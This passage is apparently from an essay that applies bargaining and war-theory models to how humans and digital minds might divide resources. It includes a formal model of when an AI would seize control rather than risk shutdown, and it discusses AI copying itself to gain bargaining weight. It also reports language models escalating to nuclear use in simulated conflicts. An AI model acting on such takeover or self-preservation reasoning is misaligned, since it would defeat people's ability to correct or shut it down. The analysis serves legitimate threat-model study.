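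An input gives its supplier leverage only if the AI cannot get it elsewhere. Some proposals would use control of chips and data centres to govern AI. This could preserve human leverage, but only for the people who control the hardware.

Mohseni calculates how this could affect a population in which an elite of 5% controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs a care level of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The calculation assumes that everyone else has less than half the elite's bargaining weight and would lose 80% of their old payoff in a conflict, compared with 20% for the elite. These assumptions produce the gap, because with the elite's figures everyone else would need no care at an independence of 0.5. The two-towns example makes the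 lower bargaining weight plausible, since people who can replace one another bargain weakly.

### Who can switch models off in late 2026

Companies control the most capable models directly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job in which the company's models produce output. The system stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system fails. If this works as designed, a model that disabled the system would stop its own output.

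OpenAI does not own all the machines its models run on. An OpenAI job advertisement describes work with large cloud companies, firms that rent out data-centre space, and other outside operators. The owners of that hardware could presumably cut off its power.

Governments can also restrict models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to an Anthropic statement carried by Fortune (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models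 in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Officials therefore decided which people could use the models, much as Mohseni's elite decides who benefits from its control of the AI's inputs. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finalized a framework for such models in August but declined to publish it. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one commentator suspected that the June order was motivated more by a feud between the administration and Anthropic than by fear of the model. If so, officials were using their control over AI as leverage against other humans.

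These episodes do not show whether anyone could stop an AI that resisted, because the order applied to users and Anthropic cooperated. Control is also much weaker once a developer has published a model's weights. Willison (2026) described running the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. Neither its developer nor a government can switch off every such copy.

In terms of Mohseni's model, an AI that humans could shut down completely would produce nothing if talks failed, so it would do better to accept almost any share than to refuse, however independent it was in other ways. But the people who shut it down would also lose its services, so a government whose hospitals and power stations relied on it might hesitate to do so.

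### Comparative advantage

The standard economic reason to expect trade between unequal parties is that both can gain from it, even when one is better at every task. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to design 100 circuits or inspect 10 pipelines, while a person can design one circuit or inspect one pipeline in an hour. The AI gives up 10 designs for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI trades the person 5 designs for each inspection.

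Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built a tool to illustrate this principle, but according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, he acknowledges that the principle is not enough to ensure that humans flourish. The person in the example also uses land and energy. If the AI could use those to produce more than the 5 designs an hour it gains from trade, it would be better off taking them and going without the inspections. Mohseni's condition expresses the same limit. If human help adds 3% to what the AI can produce, the AI will give up at most 3% of the resources for it, while humans in the earlier example need 10%.

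Useful work may earn little if the buyer has other suppliers. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) compares trading with a superintelligence to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault might value the biscuit at more than $77, but he will not pay that much if someone else sells one for less.

Tractors and motor vehicles replaced most of the horses and mules in the United States, which is a discouraging precedent for human workers. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans are unlikely to share that fate, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AI. Its author nevertheless agrees with a commenter that comparative advantage guarantees work but not wages high enough to buy food. The author also expects humans to own AIs and spend the gains on things other humans can make, but that would not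 help if digital minds kept the gains for their own goals.

AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* gives a better reason to expect some trade. The main reason people do not trade with ants is that they cannot communicate with them, but humans and AI could communicate. Communication would let humans offer whatever useful services they still had, but it would not make those services more valuable.

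### Growth that makes humans cheap to keep

Another reply is that growth might leave humans needing only a tiny part of the economy, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If resources became 1,000 times as productive in human hands, an AI that didn't care about humans might still give them a share until its independence reached 0.999, as long as 0.1% of the resources was also enough to keep humans working.

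Digital minds that no longer depend on humans at all would still give something up by making even a small concession to them. Yudkowsky argues that expecting a superintelligence to spare Earth a little sunlight is like expecting Bernard Arnault to give a stranger $77 out of $170 billion. Being able to afford the gift easily does not give Arnault a reason to make it.

Growth is more reassuring if the AI cares at least a little. With human productivity at 10,000 and the AI's capability at 100, even an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would need a care level of only about 0.03. Mohseni doubts that the required care can keep falling indefinitely, because technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point. If AI capability kept rising after that point, the required care would start to rise again.

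### An AI that does not need humans

Matthew Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as humans become less important to the economy, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will also have less reason to do so. Modern people rarely have reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who do not stand in their way, but they might if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments.

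Mohseni agrees that humans would keep their old position, and so lose nothing from conflict, if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. But an AI can take resources without being hostile, for example by outbidding people for farmland and electricity. If humans lost a fifth of their pre-AI payoff this way, a fully independent and uncaring AI would leave them with about 0.51 instead of 0.63.

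Barnett considers a similar objection based on wild animals, which people harm by clearing forests even though the animals pose no threat. He expects humans to fare better because they can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. AIs might also protect weaker agents because they expect more advanced AIs to overtake them one day.

A commenter replied that being able to negotiate might not help much. AIs that did not care about humans could jointly demand humans' property in exchange for peace. As the AIs stood to lose less from a war and humans had less to offer, the terms would get worse, until humans might gain only a less painful death. Barnett answered that AIs would create so much wealth that extortion would not leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, though he acknowledged he had not fully defended this view. In Mohseni's model, greater total wealth does not guarantee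 that humans would be no worse off. In the earlier example, humans end up below their baseline although resources are ten times as productive in their hands.

Barnett's argument is most convincing for an AI with limited goals. Mohseni accepts that such an AI could satisfy people with few resources if they wanted only food, housing and other goods. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, which has a reason to resist any correction that would interfere with its goal. The more effective their oversight is, the more the AI must care about them to accept it. Satisfying people who value that control therefore requires the AI to care about them to some degree, even if it has no use for their land or energy.

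## Military force and the cost of fighting

If failed talks could lead to war, the disagreement point depends on who would probably win and how much the fighting would cost. Both sides know in advance that a war would waste resources, so they should prefer to agree peacefully on roughly the division the war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed that such agreements exist under very broad conditions and asked why parties sometimes fail to reach one.

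### The bargaining range

Suppose humans and a digital side are dividing one unit of resources, each side values every part of it equally, and the winner of a war would take everything. Let p be the digital side's chance of winning, and let c_D and c_H be the costs of fighting to the digital side and humans. On average, war is worth p − c_D to the digital side and 1 − p − c_H to humans. These are their reservation values, the least that each would accept rather than fight.

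The bargaining range contains every division that both sides prefer to war. Here it includes every human share between

1 − p − c_H and 1 − p + c_D

The range of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their two costs of fighting added together, so such a division always exists if fighting is costly. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

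If the digital side would win with probability 0.7 and fighting would cost each side 0.1, war is worth 0.6 to the digital side and 0.2 to humans. Humans can therefore get between 0.2 and 0.4. The surplus is 1 − (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.2, which is exactly the total cost of fighting, because all that peace adds is the saving of that cost. Splitting the surplus equally gives humans

1 − p + ½(c_D − c_H)

When the costs are equal, the last term is zero and the human share equals the human chance of victory, here 0.3. If the digital side's chance rises to 0.95, the human share falls to 0.05. War is then worth −0.05 to humans, so they would rather hand over everything than fight.

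The division reflects each side's odds of winning less closely if one side has more to lose from fighting. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the resources instead of imposing a fixed loss on each side. The likely winner then bears most of the expected loss, which helps the weaker side in the negotiation.

| Digital side's chance of winning | Cost of fighting | Range for the human share | Even split of the surplus |
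|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 to each side | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 to each side | 0 to 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | A fifth of the resources | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.001 to the digital side, 0.1 to humans | 0 to 0.051 | 0.0005 |

These even splits use war as the disagreement point. But war would end the talks, and Binmore argued that such an exit only sets a minimum for each side's share. In the first row, if humans already hold 0.35, the digital side has 0.65 and would get only 0.6 by fighting, so its threat is not credible and humans can keep what they have. If humans held 0.6, the digital side would gain by attacking, and humans would have to give up resources until they held 0.4. In both cases, humans would end up with more than the 0.3 they get from the even split.

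### What has to be true for a range to exist

Fearon's result requires both sides to recognize that there is one true probability of victory. If both people in the $100 example were sure they would win, each would value fighting at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Rational parties can disagree this much only if each knows something the other does not.

Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Dislike of gambling widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war, so some would exist even if fighting had no cost. But it can also weaken the side that has it. If the human payoff is √x, as in the running example, a war with a payoff of 0.2 is no better for humans than a guaranteed 4% of the resources. In the first row of the table, the range then runs from 0.04 to 0.4, and the Nash solution gives humans about 19% instead of 30%.

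The last requirement is that the parties can divide what they are fighting over. A throne fails this requirement because only one prince can sit on it. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because parties can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Humans and digital minds could likewise settle a dispute over a single power grid if one side paid the other to give it up.

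### Applying the model to AI and humanity

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason about what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. Even without a government of their own or much central coordination, these AIs could pool money through digital banking, go on strike, or fight a guerrilla war inside an existing country.

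Goldstein nevertheless thinks war is a serious risk, because the two sides may disagree about who would win, may expect AI to grow stronger after any deal, and may be unable to agree on limits to the fighting. He suggests more trade as one remedy. He and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AIs property and contract rights, which could encourage such trade.

He leaves out much weaker systems because they pose little danger, and much stronger ones because models of strategic conflict do not apply when one side can easily destroy the other. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side's cost of fighting approaches zero.

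A bargaining range still exists in that case, but it contains almost nothing for the weaker side. The most that the digital side will leave humans is 1 − p + c_D, which is just its own cost of fighting if it is certain to win. In the last row of the table, humans still have a 5% chance of victory, but splitting the gains from avoiding war evenly gives them only 0.05% of the resources. Humans have much more to lose from a war than the digital side does, so they gain far more from avoiding one, and to equalize the gains they must accept a smaller share of the resources.

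Mohseni recommends preserving people's ability to inflict losses on AI. A long peace would not show that this ability was secure, because the two sides could be racing to grow during it. Bostrom and Shulman think a race that lasts until one side has overwhelming military dominance may be more likely than an early attack with heavy losses. The dominant side could then coerce the other with few losses of its own, which makes coercion more attractive.

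### Agreeing on limits to a war

Parties that fail to avoid a war can still limit it, for example by sparing cities. Goldstein illustrates why this is difficult with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Both get 0.4 if they both choose limited war and 0.1 if they both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, and with these payoffs it should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

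The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, which are options that each side expects the other to choose because they stand out. If players win a prize for naming the same positive number without talking, they tend to choose 1. Armies at war have likewise stopped at coastlines and refrained from using gas or nuclear weapons. Schelling thought such limits work better when each side can answer a violation in kind.

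Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would have few such limits available. Any AI might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians to spare in return for sparing human ones. AIs may have no territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans.

Some of his remedies would create the missing symmetry. Humans could give AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that fighting might stop at its border. The two sides could also publish lists pairing each human city with a cluster of computers that could be destroyed in return, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. But digital minds with backups elsewhere might lose little when a cluster was destroyed, so it would be hard to match the loss of a city.

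A lack of focal points would make a war worse, but it would not clearly make war more likely. Goldstein's payoffs imply that avoiding a limited war saves 20% of the resources at stake, while avoiding a total war saves 80%. Two sides that expected total war would therefore have more reason to settle than two sides that expected a limited one.

The taboo on nuclear weapons is one of the strongest human focal points, but it did not stop recent language models from escalating in simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players simultaneously chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Full strategic attacks were rare. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

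GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games with a deadline and none of those without one. When it faced defeat and time was running out, it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A human negotiator who sets a deadline to force a concession might provoke an attack instead.

The models played national leaders against other models, with no lives or goals of their own at stake, so the games are weak evidence about a war between AI and humans. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also points out that Payne ran every game in English.

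### A model of takeover without bargaining

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would do better to seize control than to go on working under people who might shut it down. The AI earns 1 point in each period that it runs. It values each period γ times as much as the one before, and if it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability q in every period. Cooperation is then worth

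1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

If the AI instead takes over at once, it pays a cost C, earns nothing in that period, and then runs forever without any risk of shutdown. This is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C

In Saklakov's model, an AI with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period values cooperation at 50.25 points and a takeover at 99, before subtracting the cost of taking over (C). It will therefore take over if C is less than 48.75 points. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is 3.74. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, the AI would not take over even if C were zero, because it cares too little about the future. Saklakov assigns a very large C to an AI that strongly objects to harming people.

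Humans also have a choice between trusting the AI and trying to shut it down first. Peace is a stable equilibrium only if a takeover would leave the AI worse off than cooperating. Otherwise the AI has no reason to spare people who trust it, so humans have a reason to strike first. Even if a takeover would leave the AI worse off, each side might attack because it expects the other to.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which may make conflict look more attractive than it is. If a failed attempt ended in shutdown, the AI with γ = 0.99 would need about a 51% chance of success to attempt a takeover, even if fighting caused it no losses. The model also assumes one AI, one human authority and a constant risk of shutdown.

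The analysis also omits bargaining, which could change the result. Suppose fighting lowered that AI's payoff from a takeover by 20 points. It would attack at a 1% risk of shutdown, but would prefer to cooperate if humans cut the risk below about 0.27%. Humans could instead raise its reward for cooperating by about 57%, as long as it could not get the same raise by taking over. As in Fearon's model, the AI prefers some peaceful outcomes to fighting. But it would have to trust humans to keep the deal, and humans might not want to give up so much control.

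### Compromise between value systems

Fearon's surplus comes from avoiding the cost of war, but parties with different values can gain from compromise even if fighting would cost nothing. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to control the first AI with general human abilities, where the winner will decide the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each group has a 50% chance of winning and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

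The two groups could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals while keeping some of every species. They would start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. Tomasik supposes that both groups would rate this outcome at about 60. Each gets most of what it cares about because their priorities differ.

The side more likely to win still gets better terms. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the race would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Assuming one plausible curve of possible compromises, Tomasik finds that the Nash solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. He concludes that compromises inevitably give more to those with more power, however unfair that seems.

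Bargaining strength can come from what a side has to offer as well as from its odds of winning. In another of his examples, one side wants only paperclips and has a two-thirds chance of winning, while the other wants only staples. If neither side minds risk and fighting is free, a two-to-one split is no better for either side than fighting. But if the staple makers could fit paperclips inside their staples, they could offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources.

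Compromise is harder with a party that prefers to gamble. Tomasik describes an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. It would rather have a 50% chance of getting all the available matter than a guaranteed half, which it values only a quarter as much as the whole. Suppose a digital side with such preferences had a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would lose each side 5% of the value it places on having all the resources. The digital side would need about 81% of the resources to accept peace. Humans who valued every unit equally would need 25%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no fixed division could satisfy both sides.

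The two sides could still draw lots, with each side's odds matching its chance of winning a war, and avoid the cost of fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A lottery for all the world's resources would be harder to honour, because the loser would have to hand over everything without a fight.

### Capturing hardware intact

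Conquerors who massacre a human population lose what it would have produced. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could instead hack or replace digital minds and leave the hardware running. The attacker would then take over what the minds had been producing, which makes attacking more profitable.

Suppose humans hold half of all resources and would have a 60% chance of winning a war against the digital side. If the war would destroy half of everything, attacking would get humans 30% of the original resources on average, so they do better by keeping the peace. If they could capture the data centres with only 5% of the total destroyed, attacking would get them 57% on average. The digital side would then have to hand over at least another 7% of all resources to prevent an attack.

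Capture with small losses also leaves less room for mistakes. The bargaining range for the human share shrinks from 0.3–0.8 to 0.57–0.62. If each side overestimated its own chance of winning by three percentage points, neither would offer terms that the other would accept.

The digital side could make itself a less attractive target by rigging its data centres to destroy themselves if captured, at the risk of losing them by accident. Retaliation is a less reliable deterrent because it depends on identifying the attacker. Bostrom and Shulman warn that peace would be less stable if it became harder to tell who had carried out a cyberattack.

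## How copying changes the division

Digital minds can change a bargain by copying themselves, even if the copies make them no stronger or richer, because the result also depends on how many parties have to agree. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both extend to any number of parties. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, with one factor for each party. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain and makes that fraction as high as possible.

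### Copies that want their own shares

Suppose one human delegation and n digital parties are dividing one unit of resources. Each party's benefit is proportional to its share, and every party gets nothing unless all of them agree. The digital parties are copies of one mind, but each values only its own share, perhaps because it wants to run faster.

The Nash product is then the product of n + 1 shares that add up to 1. If two shares differed, replacing both with their average would raise the product, so the product is largest when all the shares are equal. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, which is the whole unit for every party, so the shares are again equal. Both solutions give humans 1/(n + 1), which is half when they face one digital party and a tenth when they face nine.

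### Copies that want the same thing

Now suppose all the copies want as many factories as possible and do not care which copy builds them. If humans get a share x, every copy has a payoff of 1 − x, and the Nash product is

x × (1 − x)^n

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − x = nx, so humans again get 1/(n + 1). Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the largest possible gain is still 1 for humans and for each copy. This solution requires x = 1 − x, so humans get half regardless of the number of copies.

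The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, so a gain shared by nine copies counts nine times. Starting from an equal split with nine copies, moving one hundredth of the resources to the digital side lowers the other party's gain by 2% and raises each copy's gain by 2%, so the product rises by about 17%. Kalai–Smorodinsky only requires that every party get the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Copies always get the same fraction as each other, so a ninth copy adds no new requirement.

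In the running example, where humans get a payoff of √x from a share x, the Nash product with n copies peaks when 1 − x = 2nx, so humans get 1/(2n + 1). Going from one copy to nine cuts the human share from 1/3 to 1/19. The result is the same if each copy wants its own share, because splitting the digital side's resources equally only divides the product by a constant. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, humans keep 0.382 if the copies share a goal. If each copy wants its own share, the condition becomes √x = (1 − x)/n, and the human share falls as n grows.

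| Digital parties | Nash, in both cases | Kalai–Smorodinsky, own shares | Kalai–Smorodinsky, same goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.382 |
| 9 | 0.053 | 0.012 | 0.382 |
| 99 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.382 |

When several copies each want their own share, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives humans less than the Nash solution does, because it gives every party the same fraction of its maximum payoff. With nine copies, humans need only 1.2% of the resources to get 11% of their maximum payoff, while each copy needs 11% of the resources to reach the same fraction.

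Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001), in *Replication invariance on NTU games*, call the two kinds of copying conflictual and non-conflictual. The distinction also matters when a party only pretends to copy itself. According to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), a player can often get more under the Nash solution by splitting its interests between two nominally independent agents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution prevents this if each agent receives the same payoff as the original player, but not if the agents divide that payoff between them.

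### Copies as bargaining weight

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that replicating the players in an ordinary Nash bargain produces exactly the weighted Nash solutions. The case of a shared goal shows why. If m human delegations want one thing and n digital copies want another, the Nash product is

(human gain)^m × (digital gain)^n

Taking the (m + n)th root leaves the maximum in the same place and turns the expression into a weighted Nash product with a human weight of m/(m + n). If one human delegation faces nine copies, the human weight is 1/10, and humans get the same 1/19 of the resources in the running example. Replication can produce any weight that is a fraction of whole numbers, and *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989) notes that the remaining weights are limits of such replications.

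Humans could add seats too. In the running example, they need a weight of 2/3 to get half of the resources, so against nine copies they would need 18 delegations with the same goal. The digital side could respond by making more copies, and both sides could keep adding seats indefinitely unless they first settle which copies should have one.

In one model of negotiation, extra seats could give a party extra power. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, describe a procedure by Hart and Mas-Colell in which a randomly chosen party proposes a division in each round. If anyone rejects the proposal, the talks either continue or collapse. As the chance of collapse approaches zero, the result approaches the Nash solution.

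Suppose humans and nine copies each want their own share, and a rejection has a 10% chance of ending the talks. Each party expects 0.1 of the resources on average if talks continue, so it will accept 0.09 now. When humans propose, they offer 0.09 to each copy and keep 0.19. When a copy proposes, humans get 0.09. Humans propose only one time in ten, so their average is 0.1. If the digital side counted as a single party, humans would propose half the time and get half the resources on average.

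### Why merging can hurt

Claimants can weaken their bargaining position by uniting, the reverse of gaining by splitting up. John Harsanyi called attention to this result, now known as the joint-bargaining paradox. Three equal claimants dividing one unit get 1/3 each. If two of them merge and bargain as a single party, the Nash solution gives that party half, so its members get 1/4 each. The third claimant's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

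Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *A group bargaining solution*, apply the Nash solution both between groups and within them. Their solution maximizes the product of all the individual gains after raising each gain to the power of

1 / (number of members in that party's group)

A group's exponents add up to 1, so a large group counts for no more than a single person. When the parties divide one unit and value every bit of it equally, each member gets 1 / (number of groups × size of its group), so each member of the merged pair gets 1 / (2 × 2) = 1/4. A group whose members are all alike can therefore send one representative without changing the result. Bergantiños and colleagues prove that five other solutions for groups give the same answer in such bargains.

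If nine copies that each wanted their own share united into one party, each copy's share would fall from 1/10 to 1/18, and the human share would rise from 1/10 to 1/2. Humans would therefore prefer to negotiate with one digital party, while the copies would prefer to negotiate separately. By the same reasoning, humans would gain from negotiating as several parties. Nine countries that each had to consent to a deal with one digital party would together get 9/10 of the resources.

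Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by the "right to talk". *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) summarizes their argument that merging replaces the members' separate rights to talk with a single one, which helps everyone outside the group. Vidal-Puga interprets the right to talk as a chance to make proposals, and studies a procedure in which a group proposes as often as its members would have separately. Under this procedure, the three claimants still get 1/3 each after two of them merge.

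Under this procedure, even a member who contributes nothing can strengthen a group. In Vidal-Puga's example, two parties who need each other's consent split one unit equally. One of them then forms a group with a third party whose consent nobody needs. Their combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the third party gets 1/12 of the unit. Hart and Kurz compare such a member to a spouse whom a negotiator has to consult before agreeing. A digital mind could create such a member by copying itself.

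A designer can give a group more weight than a single party but less than its full headcount. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to c^α, where c is the number of members and α is a constant of zero or more. If the humans count as one member, face nine copies, and both sides value every unit equally, the humans get half when α is 0, a quarter when α is 1/2, and a tenth when α is 1. The axioms do not determine α, so choosing it requires a further argument about how much group size should count.

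### When merging pays

The paradox arises in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. Each party can block the deal, so two parties that merge have one veto instead of two. Chae and Heidhues find that merging can be advantageous when some parties can achieve something without the rest.

Vidal-Puga illustrates this with an example from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis (2003). Two small parties can make 1 each alone and 2.5 together. A larger party can make about 2.69 alone, 3.88 with one of the small parties and 5.19 with both. Under the Shapley value, which bases each party's share on what it adds to groups, each small party gets about 1.22 by bargaining separately. If the two bargain as one group with one right to talk, each gets 1.25, because they can make 2.5 without the larger party.

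If private information prevented the small parties from making more than 2 together, merging would lower each one's payoff from about 1.135 to 1.125, because the group would have no better fallback to make up for the lost right to talk. If both members kept their rights to talk, each would get about 1.167, so merging would still benefit them.

Parties in separate negotiations can also gain by merging. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, study cable companies that negotiate with different broadcasters in different markets. A merged company can count on its income from one market if talks fail in the other, which may make it bolder. Its members also share the risk of a breakdown.

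For example, suppose two towns each negotiate with a different, unrelated digital party over a separate unit of resources. If each town's payoff is the square root of what it receives, each gets a third of its unit under the Nash solution. If the towns merge, share everything equally, and treat the outcome of one negotiation as settled while conducting the other, they get about 46% of each unit. Digital parties that also have diminishing returns could gain in the same way by merging across negotiations with different governments.

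Even in pure bargaining, members of a group can avoid the paradox by signing a contract about how to share their proceeds while continuing to bargain as individuals. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, reports that such contracts make no difference when everyone values each additional unit as much as the last, but they can help parties with diminishing returns.

Imai's example has the same payoffs as the running example, but with two human delegations instead of one. Without a contract, the Nash solution gives half of the resources to the digital side and a quarter to each delegation. If the delegations sent a single representative, they would get only a third between them. They could instead agree that, out of a total of y, one delegation gets 0.6y² and the other gets the rest. The first delegation's payoff is the square root of its share, so it now rises in proportion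 to y, and the delegation bargains as toughly as a party without diminishing returns. If offers follow one another quickly enough, the two delegations together get about two thirds of the resources. The first gets about 0.27 and the second about 0.40, both more than the 0.25 each would get without the contract.

The contract works by changing how much the delegation values each additional gain, but only if the digital side believes the contract is binding. If the digital side has diminishing returns, its copies could sign similar contracts with one another.

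### Who should give something up for a newcomer

When a new party arrives and the resources stay the same, someone usually has to give something up. Population monotonicity requires that no existing party gain from the arrival while another loses. *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* proves that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies this requirement along with efficiency, scale invariance, continuity and equal treatment of the parties regardless of their names.

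The Nash solution can violate population monotonicity when a copy shares the original's goal. Suppose humans and one digital mind each get half of the resources, and the mind then makes a copy that wants the same factories. The human share falls to 1/3, while the original's payoff rises to 2/3. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the humans and the original both stay at 1/2, because the original's share already serves the copy's goal.

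Newcomers with different goals can cause the same problem. According to a review of *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988), the Nash solution satisfies population monotonicity when the parties divide a single good, but can violate it when they divide two or more. Suppose there is one unit of land and one of electricity. Humans need equal amounts of both, and a digital party wants only electricity. The Nash solution gives each a payoff of 1/2 and leaves half of the land idle. Then a second digital party arrives that wants only land, which it will turn into forest.

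| | Humans | First digital party | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomer, both solutions | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| After, Nash | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| After, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the Nash solution, humans lose land to the forest, and the electricity they can no longer use goes to the first digital party. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the newcomer only the land that nobody was using.

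*Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) presents the requirement as a form of solidarity and assumes that everyone considers the newcomer's claims at least as legitimate as their own. That assumption is natural for a child born into a community, but much less so when one side of a bargain can create newcomers at will. If copying turns one digital mind into nine, each wanting its own share, population monotonicity is satisfied when humans and the original mind both fall from a half to a tenth. A mind that cared only about itself would have no reason to make such copies. But a mind or company that cared about the digital side's total would see it rise from a half to nine tenths as the human share fell.

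The requirement also applies only when newcomers leave the original parties' opportunities unchanged. Thomson (1985), in *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, acknowledges that newcomers may bring their own resources, but argues that fixed resources are a useful test of a solution. If each additional copy wants its own share, it would have to bring half a unit of resources for humans to keep their original half unit. Copies that come with new solar panels and processors might do this, but copies that only divide existing hardware would not.

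### Side deals

So far, the parties have had no way to cut anyone out of a deal. If some of them can leave together, an agreement is stable only if no group could make all its members better off by leaving. Economists call the set of such agreements the core. In *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, Compte and Jehiel (2010) define a solution that picks the agreement in the core with the largest product of payoffs. They show that very patient bargainers will reach this agreement if their negotiations have an efficient and stable outcome. Such an outcome requires more than a core that contains at least one agreement.

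Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, derive a similar rule from axioms. As in Nash's theory, the rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their individual fallbacks, but a group's ability to leave only sets a minimum on what its members receive. That ability has no effect if the group would do no better by leaving, much like the exit threats Binmore discussed.

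Suppose humans and two digital parties would each get a third of a total of 1, and the digital parties could make 0.6 together without humans. That option would not change the division, because they already receive two thirds. If they could make 0.8, they would have to receive at least that much, and humans would get 0.2. If the 0.8 were treated as a fallback and subtracted before the division, only 0.2 would be left to split three ways, and humans would get about 0.07.

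Humans can also make side deals, which can reverse the effect of copying. Suppose humans can produce 0.9 units with either of two copies, and adding the other copy produces another 0.1. Each copy wants its own share, and the copies can produce nothing without humans. Neither copy can then hold out for more than 0.1, because humans and the other copy would do better without it. Humans get 0.8, compared with 0.5 with only one digital party. With nine such copies, any one of which would be enough to produce 0.9, the human share rises to about 0.89.

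Copying therefore strengthens the digital side if every copy can block the deal, but weakens it if humans can choose among competing copies. The two copies could avoid this competition by merging, which would raise each copy's payoff from 0.1 to 0.25. Copies that all wanted the same factories would not need to merge, since none of them would gain by offering humans a better deal than the others.

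Side deals can also prevent a full agreement. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three countries decide how much pollution to prevent. Each unit prevented is worth 1 to every country, and preventing z units costs a country z³/3. If all three cooperate, they gain about 10.39 in total, or 3.46 each. But a country that leaves can expect the other two to keep cooperating, so it gets about 3.50 by benefiting from their efforts while doing less itself. All three countries can make this threat, and no division of 10.39 can give each of them 3.50. The likely result is that two countries reach an agreement and the third stays out, which gives the two that agree about 2.89 each and lowers the total to 9.27.

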